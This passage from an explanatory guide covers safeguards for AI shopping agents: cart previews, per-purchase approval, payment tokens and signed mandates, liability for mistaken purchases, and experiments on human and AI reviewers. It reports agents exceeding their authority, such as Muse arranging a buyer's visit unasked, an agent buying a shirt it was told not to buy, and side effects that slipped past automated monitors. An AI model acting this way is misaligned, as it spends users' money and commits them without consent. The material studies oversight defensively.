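| Charge today | $79 | $107 | $116 |
| Later charges | $24 a month for pods, until cancelled | None | None |
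| Arrives | Thursday | Friday | Thursday |
| Returns | Unopened only | 30 days, buyer pays $15 postage | 60 days, free |

All three totals are under $120, so the agent shows all three carts. If the preview listed only today's charge, Shop A would look $28 cheaper than Shop B. But the second monthly charge would bring Shop A's total to $127, and the user would keep paying for someone else's coffee until they cancelled. Shop A's offer might be a fair deal for a person buying their own machine, so the agent shouldn't drop that cart without asking.

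Shop C costs $9 more than Shop B, but it delivers a day earlier and saves $15 in return postage if the sister sends the machine back. Considering postage alone, the extra $9 is worth paying only if the chance of a return is above 60%. The user picks Shop B and presses "Buy for $107, or up to $112 if the price changes".

Just before paying, software reads Shop B's checkout page again. Delivery has gone up from $9 to $11, so the total is $109, which the user's approval covers. The software also checks that the cart holds one machine of the right model and that the order includes no later charges, which need their own check because a free trial adds nothing to today's total. The software then pays, and the agent compares the receipt with the approval and empties the other two carts.

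| Step | Simulated or real |
|---|---|
| Read product pages and prices | Real, no side effects |
| Fill three guest carts | Real but reversible |
| Enter the ZIP code | Real, and the shop may keep it |
| Predict what happens after "Place order" | Simulated |
| Show the carts and record the choice | No effect outside the agent |
| Read the checkout page again | Real, no side effects |
| Pay $109 | Real, and undoing it costs money |
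| Read the receipt | Real, no side effects |
| Empty the other carts | Real, reverses an earlier step |

A rehearsal can give real information to shops, which a builder who thinks of it as entirely simulated may overlook. Many shops ask for an email address early in the checkout and send reminders to people who don't finish. If the agent entered the sister's address, Shop A might email her about her present on Tuesday. The agent can usually get a delivery price with just a ZIP code.

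### How ChatGPT Wallet and Muse ask for approval

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, handles the part of this procedure from the final review to the receipt. It works with dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, and is at first open only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes the steps:

1. The user adds a card once.
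2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.
4. The wallet records what the user allowed the agent to buy.
5. The card network issues a *payment token*, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date.

Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the wallet as the first to combine this protection with a security check for every purchase.

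The security check makes it much harder for the agent, or someone who has picked up the user's phone, to approve an order. It doesn't test whether the user has read the order, so the user could pass Face ID without noticing that the coffee machine takes large pods. The wallet's review also covers only one order, so the agent has to present any comparison of carts earlier.

Besides hiding the card number, a token can limit where and how much an agent spends. Tokens in OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout, from 2025, were valid only for specific merchants and amounts, according to VentureBeat. With a token limited to Shop B and $112, a $130 charge would fail even if the agent's own price check had a bug.

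Meta's agent Muse, which launched in September 2026, has a similar rule. *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026) explains that each purchase needs a separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. Users can pay through Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe, which can create a virtual card limited to the approved purchase. GeekRadar points out that this protects the payment details but not the choice of product, because an order for the wrong shoe size can still have a plausible total. The user should check the item, seller and delivery date when Muse presents the order, while mistakes can still be fixed by editing the basket.

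Muse has separate permissions for reading and sending email, but even a narrow permission can allow more than the user expects. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes Matt Robb, a Toronto man who was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and had a standing setting that let Muse answer messages. Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard from his building. Robb was away and had expected Muse to ask him before agreeing to a visit. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

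An approval rule tied to payments would not have caught this, because no money moved. A builder should also make the agent ask for approval before it sends a message that commits the user to something, such as a time, a price or a place.

### Letting the agent buy within limits

Users may eventually stop approving each purchase individually. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes OpenAI as expecting users eventually to delegate purchases entirely by setting "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods". Users would approve these purchases in advance, with biometric checks and records of what they had authorised. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa also expects people to approve most agent purchases at first.

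Some products already let users limit an agent's purchases. According to Fortune (2026), the payments company MoonPay launched a wallet called PayBox in July for users of Claude and ChatGPT. It lets the user restrict the agent to purchases under $100 or require a notification before each one.

If the user had approved the coffee machine purchase in advance, with a limit of $120 and the category "kitchen appliances", the agent could have bought Shop A's machine with its subscription, or a machine that takes the wrong pods. A spending limit caps the cost of a mistake but doesn't make the mistake less likely.

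A limit on each purchase doesn't restrict the total. An agent with a $100 limit could spend $475 in one afternoon on five mistaken purchases of $95 each. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends giving the agent a separate bank account with a small balance and turning on alerts for it. If the account holds $150 and has no overdraft, the agent can spend at most $150 from it, even if its software malfunctions.

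Price is also a poor guide to which purchases need a question. In the asking rule, L is the money and time the user can't get back, and asking became worthwhile when L was above $32.50. A $300 jacket with free returns may be below that amount, while a $60 non-refundable concert ticket is above it. A builder could therefore let the agent buy without asking only if:

- the unrecoverable loss is below the break-even amount
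- the order includes no later charges
- the user has bought from the shop before
- the week's total stays under a fixed limit

The condition about familiar shops guards against fake shops, which rehearsal can't detect. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that AI assistants have accidentally steered shoppers to online stores that scammers built with AI. A cart at a fake shop can show a believable product, delivery date and total, and probably a very good price.

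The payment software should enforce these conditions itself. Unlike the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment, they then don't depend on anyone's attention.

### What Google's Agent Payments Protocol records

If an agent buys without asking, the shop and the bank need evidence that the user allowed it. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is designed to provide this evidence. The announced version uses digitally signed records called *mandates*, and the signature makes any later change detectable.

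If the user is present, they approve the finished cart and sign a *cart mandate*, which lists the items and the price. If the agent will buy later without asking, the user signs an *intent mandate* in advance, which describes what the agent may buy and under what conditions. The bank and the card network receive a *payment mandate*, which records that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

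With a cart mandate for Shop B's machine, nobody could later dispute which model or price the user approved. An intent mandate for "a coffee machine that takes Brio pods, $120 at most" would leave more room for error, because a machine for large pods also matches that description.

The Fortune essay about the shirt bought against instructions argues that such records help explain a disputed purchase but don't help prevent it. It describes how an agent told not to buy could still complete a checkout. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and the access token the shop gave the agent still works. The instruction "do not buy it" stays with the agent's provider, so the shop receives only a valid token and sells the shirt.

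The essay proposes sending the limits along with the request. The provider would turn the instruction into terms that other companies' systems can enforce, in this case 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no giving another agent the power to buy. The user would approve this version before the agent started, and the provider would sign it. If software checked those limits before each action, the shop could refuse the order. According to the essay, payment systems have begun to put together the components this needs.

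The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, covers some of the same issues. It would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the government's standards institute, to find or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require records that connect the instruction, the agent's actions, the shop and the payment.

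Better records would settle disputes about what happened, but the law, the card company and the shop would still determine whether the buyer gets the money back. Records can also weaken the buyer's case. If the pods don't fit the coffee machine, the signed cart is Shop B's best evidence that it delivered exactly what the buyer approved.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

In September 2026, a coalition of large banks warned that shopping by AI agents could outpace consumer protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Existing protections deal mainly with dishonest strangers and sellers who don't deliver, and are less suited to mistakes made by the buyer's own software.

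| What went wrong | Card dispute | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sends a broken or different machine | Strong case | The shop normally has to put it right |
| The user approves a machine that takes the wrong pods | Weak case, since the shop sent what the user ordered | Depends on local law and the shop's terms |
| The agent buys when told only to compare | Uncertain, since the user gave the agent access | Depends on local law and the shop's terms |
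| A fake shop sends nothing | Strong case | Nothing to return |

Under US federal law, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person who made the charge had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A bank can argue that someone who connected a card to an agent gave it at least apparent authority. The user can answer that the authority did not extend to this purchase, and a record of the instruction would help support that answer.

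Kiplinger reports that banks treat an agent's wrong purchase as the user's responsibility. This claim comes from one interested party, Aaron Painter, who heads the identity-verification company Nametag and wants agents to verify identity more often. The article names American Express as the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect AI purchases. It advises anyone affected to contact the bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing, revoke the agent's access and take screenshots of the transactions.

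ChatGPT Wallet leaves existing card protections in place for eligible disputes, and Constantin gives a defective item as an example. A machine that works but takes the wrong pods isn't defective, so it doesn't fit that example.

In the UK, when a buyer pays by credit card, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card company liable along with the seller if the seller breaks the contract or misdescribes the goods. This would help if the shop had wrongly advertised the machine as taking small pods, but not if the agent had misread a correct description. The consumer group Which? says Section 75 covers items costing between £100 and £30,000, so Shop B's machine, at £98, would not qualify.

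Returns are often the simplest remedy. In the EU and the UK, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Exceptions include perishable food and hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so this right wouldn't have covered the eggs Operator bought. The US has no general federal right to return an online purchase, so the shop's policy matters more.

Suppose Shop B refunds the $98 for the coffee machine but not the $11 delivery charge. The user pays $15 in return postage and spends half an hour repacking, worth $10 at $20 an hour. The mistake costs $36, which is just above the break-even amount for asking. At Shop C, the user would lose the $12 delivery charge and the half hour, or $22 in total. At Shop A, the user would lose the full $79 once the sister had opened the box, and would still have to cancel the subscription. Shop A's cart is the cheapest,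 but a mistake there would cost the most, so the preview shows return terms next to the price.

### Whether error-correction laws cover the agent's mistakes

Two older laws deal with mistakes in online orders. The drafters of both had in mind a person typing into a seller's system.

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, lets an individual avoid the effect of some errors. The error must be one "made by the individual" while dealing with another party's automated system, and that system must have offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also notify the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them.

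On a plain reading, this covers a person who types 11 instead of 1, but not an agent that chooses the wrong machine. A buyer could argue that the agent is only a tool, so its error is the buyer's own. The act's official comments partly support this, since they describe such programs as tools whose users are responsible for the results. But the argument would rarely be enough, because most shops show the order for review before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct the error. A user who had seen a preview would have an even weaker case.

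Section 14 of the same act confirms that two automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. Section 10 leaves errors outside its specific rules to other law, including the ordinary law of mistake. That law rarely releases a buyer from a one-sided mistake unless the seller had reason to know of it or enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A buyer might be released from an order for 400 coffee machines to a home address, but would not be released from an order for one machine with the wrong pods.

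Article 11 of the EU's e-Commerce Directive requires sellers to give customers a way to identify and correct input errors before they place an order. It doesn't exclude orders placed through an agent, but the seller meets the duty by offering a usable way to correct the order at checkout. If the agent still orders the wrong machine, the article gives the buyer no right to cancel. The directive leaves national law to decide what happens when the seller provides no correction step. Under the UK regulations that implemented it, for example, the buyer can generally cancel.

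So neither law is likely to help a buyer whose agent chose badly at an ordinary checkout. Article 11 is still useful for rehearsal, because it requires a correction step where the agent can stop and read the order before it becomes binding.

### Shops that keep agents out

The agent could fill the three carts only because the three shops allowed it on their sites. Amazon blocked Muse from its site soon after the agent launched. United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Steele reports that the policy also covers access through travel agencies and price-comparison sites.

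Amazon does not object to agents in general, since its own "Buy for Me" feature buys from other companies' websites (CMS, a law firm, *AI shopping agents*). Walmart lets customers buy through the outside agents ChatGPT and Gemini. The shop-software company Shopify has opened its checkout to Muse (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*).

If a shop blocks the agent, the agent can't fill a cart or see the final total. It should give the user a link to check the price rather than predict the total. The agent should not pose as a person to get in, because the shop has refused it access and the user could lose their account.

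The preview should also name any important seller that the agent could not check. On the Boston-to-Chicago shortlist, "cheapest flight" would be misleading if United flew the route for $190 and the agent could not see its fares. The preview could instead say "Cheapest of the airlines checked; United does not allow agents", so that the user can decide whether to check United's fares.

Rehearsal may give shops a reason to block agents. Under the procedure above, every purchase leaves two abandoned carts, and an agent that compared ten shops would leave nine. These carts can look like the automated traffic that shops already try to keep out. *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026) describes how merchants that block agents can't tell a real buyer using Muse from a bot. A builder can reduce the number of abandoned carts by having the agent compare listed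 prices first and fill carts only at the shops with the best prices. The agent should use a shop's official connection for agents if there is one.

A shop can also reject the agent's purchase after the rehearsal has succeeded. Fraud-detection systems sometimes flag legitimate agent purchases, so the payment may fail or the shop may cancel the order later. Constantin reports that OpenAI is working with several fraud-prevention companies on this problem and has published a guide for businesses. The agent should therefore check the birthday present order again on Tuesday. If Shop B has cancelled it, the agent may still have time to offer the user Shop C's machine before Saturday.

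## Testing whether the safeguard prevents mistakes

A user can still receive the wrong coffee machine even when each part of the safeguard works. Users may not read an accurate preview, or it may make them so wary that they reject good orders too. To find out whether the safeguard helps, a builder has to test the whole process, from request to delivery.

### Five things to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Example |
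|---|---|---|
| Bad plans executed | Plans that broke an instruction or had an unwanted side effect, per 100 tasks | A machine for large pods arrives |
| Good plans refused | Share of sound plans that the user turned down | The user rejects Shop B's cart, though nothing is wrong with it |
| Outcomes the simulation missed | Differences between the preview and what happened | The machine arrives on Monday instead of Friday |
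| User time | Waiting, reading, deciding and correcting | Four minutes spent comparing three carts |
| Regret | Answers to "Would you approve this again?" after the result | The machine doesn't fit in the sister's kitchen |

The first measure counts tasks because an agent could look safer on a count of prompts by asking about 20 harmless steps. The testers should also decide in advance what makes a plan bad. Yan distinguished between whether the task required an action and whether the participant wanted the agent to do it without asking. For example, the task included booking the airport ride, but some participants may still have wanted to be asked first.

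Regret is on the list because automatic checks miss much of what people care about. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and then rate the agent. Their ratings had little relation to the benchmark's automatic check of the final database.

People can also regret a good decision because of bad luck, such as booking a flight that a storm then delayed. If testers assign participants to groups at random, such luck should affect the groups about equally, so a difference in regret between them is still informative. Testers should also ask participants whether they regret refusing a plan, since someone who turned down an $84 ticket may have paid $97 later.

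### Why fewer unsafe approvals can mislead

Someone who refuses every plan has an unsafe approval rate of zero, but also gets nothing done. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates two reasons a person might refuse more bad plans. They may have become better at telling bad plans from good ones, or just more willing to refuse on a slight suspicion.

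In the ledger study by Hossain and colleagues, the unsafe approval rate was 31 percentage points lower with the ledger than with a conventional prompt, but people also refused more legitimate requests. Under the theory's standard model, about 12 of the 31 points could come from people being more willing to refuse and the other 19 from better judgement. This split is rough because it pools the decisions of only 20 people per interface.

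### A calculation for the whole chain

Three numbers determine how many bad plans get through:

- *p*, the share of plans that are bad
- *f*, the share of bad plans whose fault appears in the preview
- *d*, the share of visible faults that lead the user to refuse

The safeguard stops a bad plan only if the fault is visible and the user refuses, so the share of all plans that are bad and still executed is

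**p(1 − fd)**

The product *fd* is the catch rate *q* from the asking rule. For *d*, the table uses the refusal rates from that one user study, 0.45 for the conventional prompt and 0.76 for the ledger. The other values are illustrative.

| Situation | p | f | d | Bad plans executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 5% | – | – | 5.0% |
| Starting point | 5% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.0% |
| Preview shows every fault | 5% | 1.0 | 0.45 | 2.8% |
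| Users refuse more visible faults | 5% | 0.9 | 0.76 | 1.6% |
| Agent makes half as many bad plans | 2.5% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.5% |

Halving the agent's error rate helps about as much as getting users to refuse more visible faults. Perfecting the preview hardly helps, because users still overlook more than half of the faults it shows. In general, raising *d* by one point lowers the rate of bad executions by *pf* points, and raising *f* by one point lowers it by *pd* points, so improving whichever of the two is lower helps more. Once *d* is high, hidden faults limit further improvement. With *f* = 0.9, users would still let through 0.5% of all plans even if they refused every visible fault.

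The 0.45 is probably too low for a visible fault, because the conventional prompt did not show the evidence for many of the violations. The formula also omits plans that go wrong after approval. At the ledger group's refusal rates, the total would rise from 1.6% to 2.4% if 1% of approved good plans failed during execution.

### Why the faults must be rare

People miss more faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

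*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Small studies tended to find the largest shifts, so the average shift may be overestimated. Searching an image also differs from reading a plan, so the findings may not carry over.

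More direct evidence comes from software work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

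The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Still, the rate is far below the 45% in the ledger study, where half of all requests were unsafe. With *d* = 0.136 and the other starting values, 4.4% of plans would be bad and executed, barely fewer than with no approval.

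Users may pay more attention to whole plans than to single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. However, users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

### An experiment with four arms

A fair test would assign people at random to one of four versions of the same agent.

| Arm | What participants see before the agent acts | What it adds to the arm above |
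|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | – |
| Approval without simulation | The written plan | Being asked |
| One simulated plan | A preview of that plan's results | Simulation |
| Several simulated plans | Previews of that plan and two others | A choice |

All participants should get the same tasks, and the last three arms should include the same first plan and a way to refuse it. After a refusal the agent should try again, so that refusing takes time, as it does in real use. Participants should also have something to lose. They could receive a budget, pay for bad purchases out of it and keep what is left.

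The testers should take the faults from records of the agent's real mistakes and include them at the rate they occur in real use. Some faults should be missing from the preview, and some, such as a fare increase, should arise after the user approves the plan. In the last arm, some faults should affect only one of the three plans, and others, such as a misread request, should affect all three.

The experiment needs more participants when bad plans are rare. Suppose users approve 40% of bad plans when they see one preview and 30% when they see three. Testers would need about 350 decisions on bad plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 5% of plans are bad, that means 7,000 decisions per group, or 175 people who each judge 40 plans. If half the plans were bad, 18 people per group would be enough, which may explain why studies include so many bad plans. Decisions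 by the same person tend to be alike, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher.

Planting extra faults to save money would distort the result. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a rare letter T among Ls. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a T. In a follow-up with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the extra trials showed the matching kind. Participants who often saw flights on the wrong date might therefore learn to check dates and little else.

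Testers should also avoid telling participants after each decision whether they were right, unless the product does. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback was associated with a larger shift towards missing rare targets.

Forty decisions may be too few for habits to form. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for about seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved over that time, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved. A builder should repeat the test with people who have used the product for months.

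### Replaying a run to see whether stepping in helped

When a reviewer stops an agent, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, solved this by running both versions:

1. An agent handles refunds, cancellations, emails and stock in a simulated online shop.
2. Before each irreversible action, a supervising AI model may replace it with another action. It can do this once per run and doesn't know whether the run is heading for failure.
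3. Software restores the exact state before that point. The agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action.
4. The supervisor's score is the difference in success rates, minus five percentage points for interrupting.

The original action serves as a placebo, like the filler notes in the earlier tests of predictions. Without it, supervisors would get credit for runs that succeeded by chance. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

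Five supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 were going to fail and 25 to succeed. The last column shows what the net score would be if only 5% of runs were going to fail.

| Supervisor | Interventions in failing runs | Gain in failing runs (points) | False alarms | Net score | Net score if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 | 2.1 |
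| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 | 0.7 |

The five supervisors' interventions raised the success rate of failing runs by less than half, even though all five look almost perfect when judged by how often they stepped in. GPT-6.1 Sol often stepped in early and made the agent read a document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. The same model did better at fixing these runs after they ended, with their failure already known (45.2 points). How well a supervisor explains past failures is therefore not a good basis for choosing one.

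False alarms did almost no damage to the successful runs, so their main drawback was the interruption, which matters more when failures are rare. At a 5% failure rate, the benefit nearly disappears for the two weakest supervisors, although false-alarm rates based on 25 runs are imprecise.

A builder can use the same method to judge users' refusals. After a user refuses a plan, the system can still run it in a sandbox, as far as that is safe, and check whether it breaks any of the user's instructions. The results give an estimate of how many good plans users refuse.

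### Accurate checks that prevent little

In one of its two tests of automatic checks, *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) had AI models classify 324 proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched human labels 79.9% of the time.

The researchers then had the model check an agent's actions during 45 whole tasks. They had added a trap to each task without changing its instruction. In one, the user wanted to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contained other history that the agent should keep. When the model blocked an action, it gave a reason, and the agent could try again up to twice.

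| Result | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed with unsafe side effects | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The check prevented two of 17 bad outcomes (12%) by turning one unsafe run into a safe one and stopping another. It also stopped one run that would have gone well. One reason for the gap is that many of the 324 actions were easy. The model was right on only 50% of the actions taken from tasks with traps. Both the agent and the checker date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

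The agent did what the instruction asked in all 45 tasks, so it would have had a perfect score without the added safety checks. A test of the safeguard therefore has to look for side effects as well as the requested result.

### What AI reviewers cannot show about people

AI reviewers are cheap enough to judge thousands of previews, and they can help a builder find faults that a preview fails to show. But the builder can't use them to measure *d*, the share of visible faults that people refuse. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Its rate stayed the same as sessions got longer, while the testers' rate fell, so an experiment with AI reviewers in place of people would have found no approval fatigue.

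Asking a model to play a user doesn't solve this. Zhou and colleagues compared real people with 31 AI-simulated users in the customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little real frustration and rated the agent more favourably than people did. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

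The result can also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate varied by up to nine points across user models. Simulated users also ran into different failures than people did, and represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. The four-arm experiment is designed to detect a difference between one preview and three that is only slightly larger than nine points.

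Some findings about AI approvers may carry over to people, but this has to be tested. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports that an agent's justifications made AI approvers more likely to accept actions that broke the rules, and that a card generated from the action's actual effect largely removed this influence. A builder could use AI approvers to narrow several versions of such a card down to the best two, then test those on people who are spending their own money.
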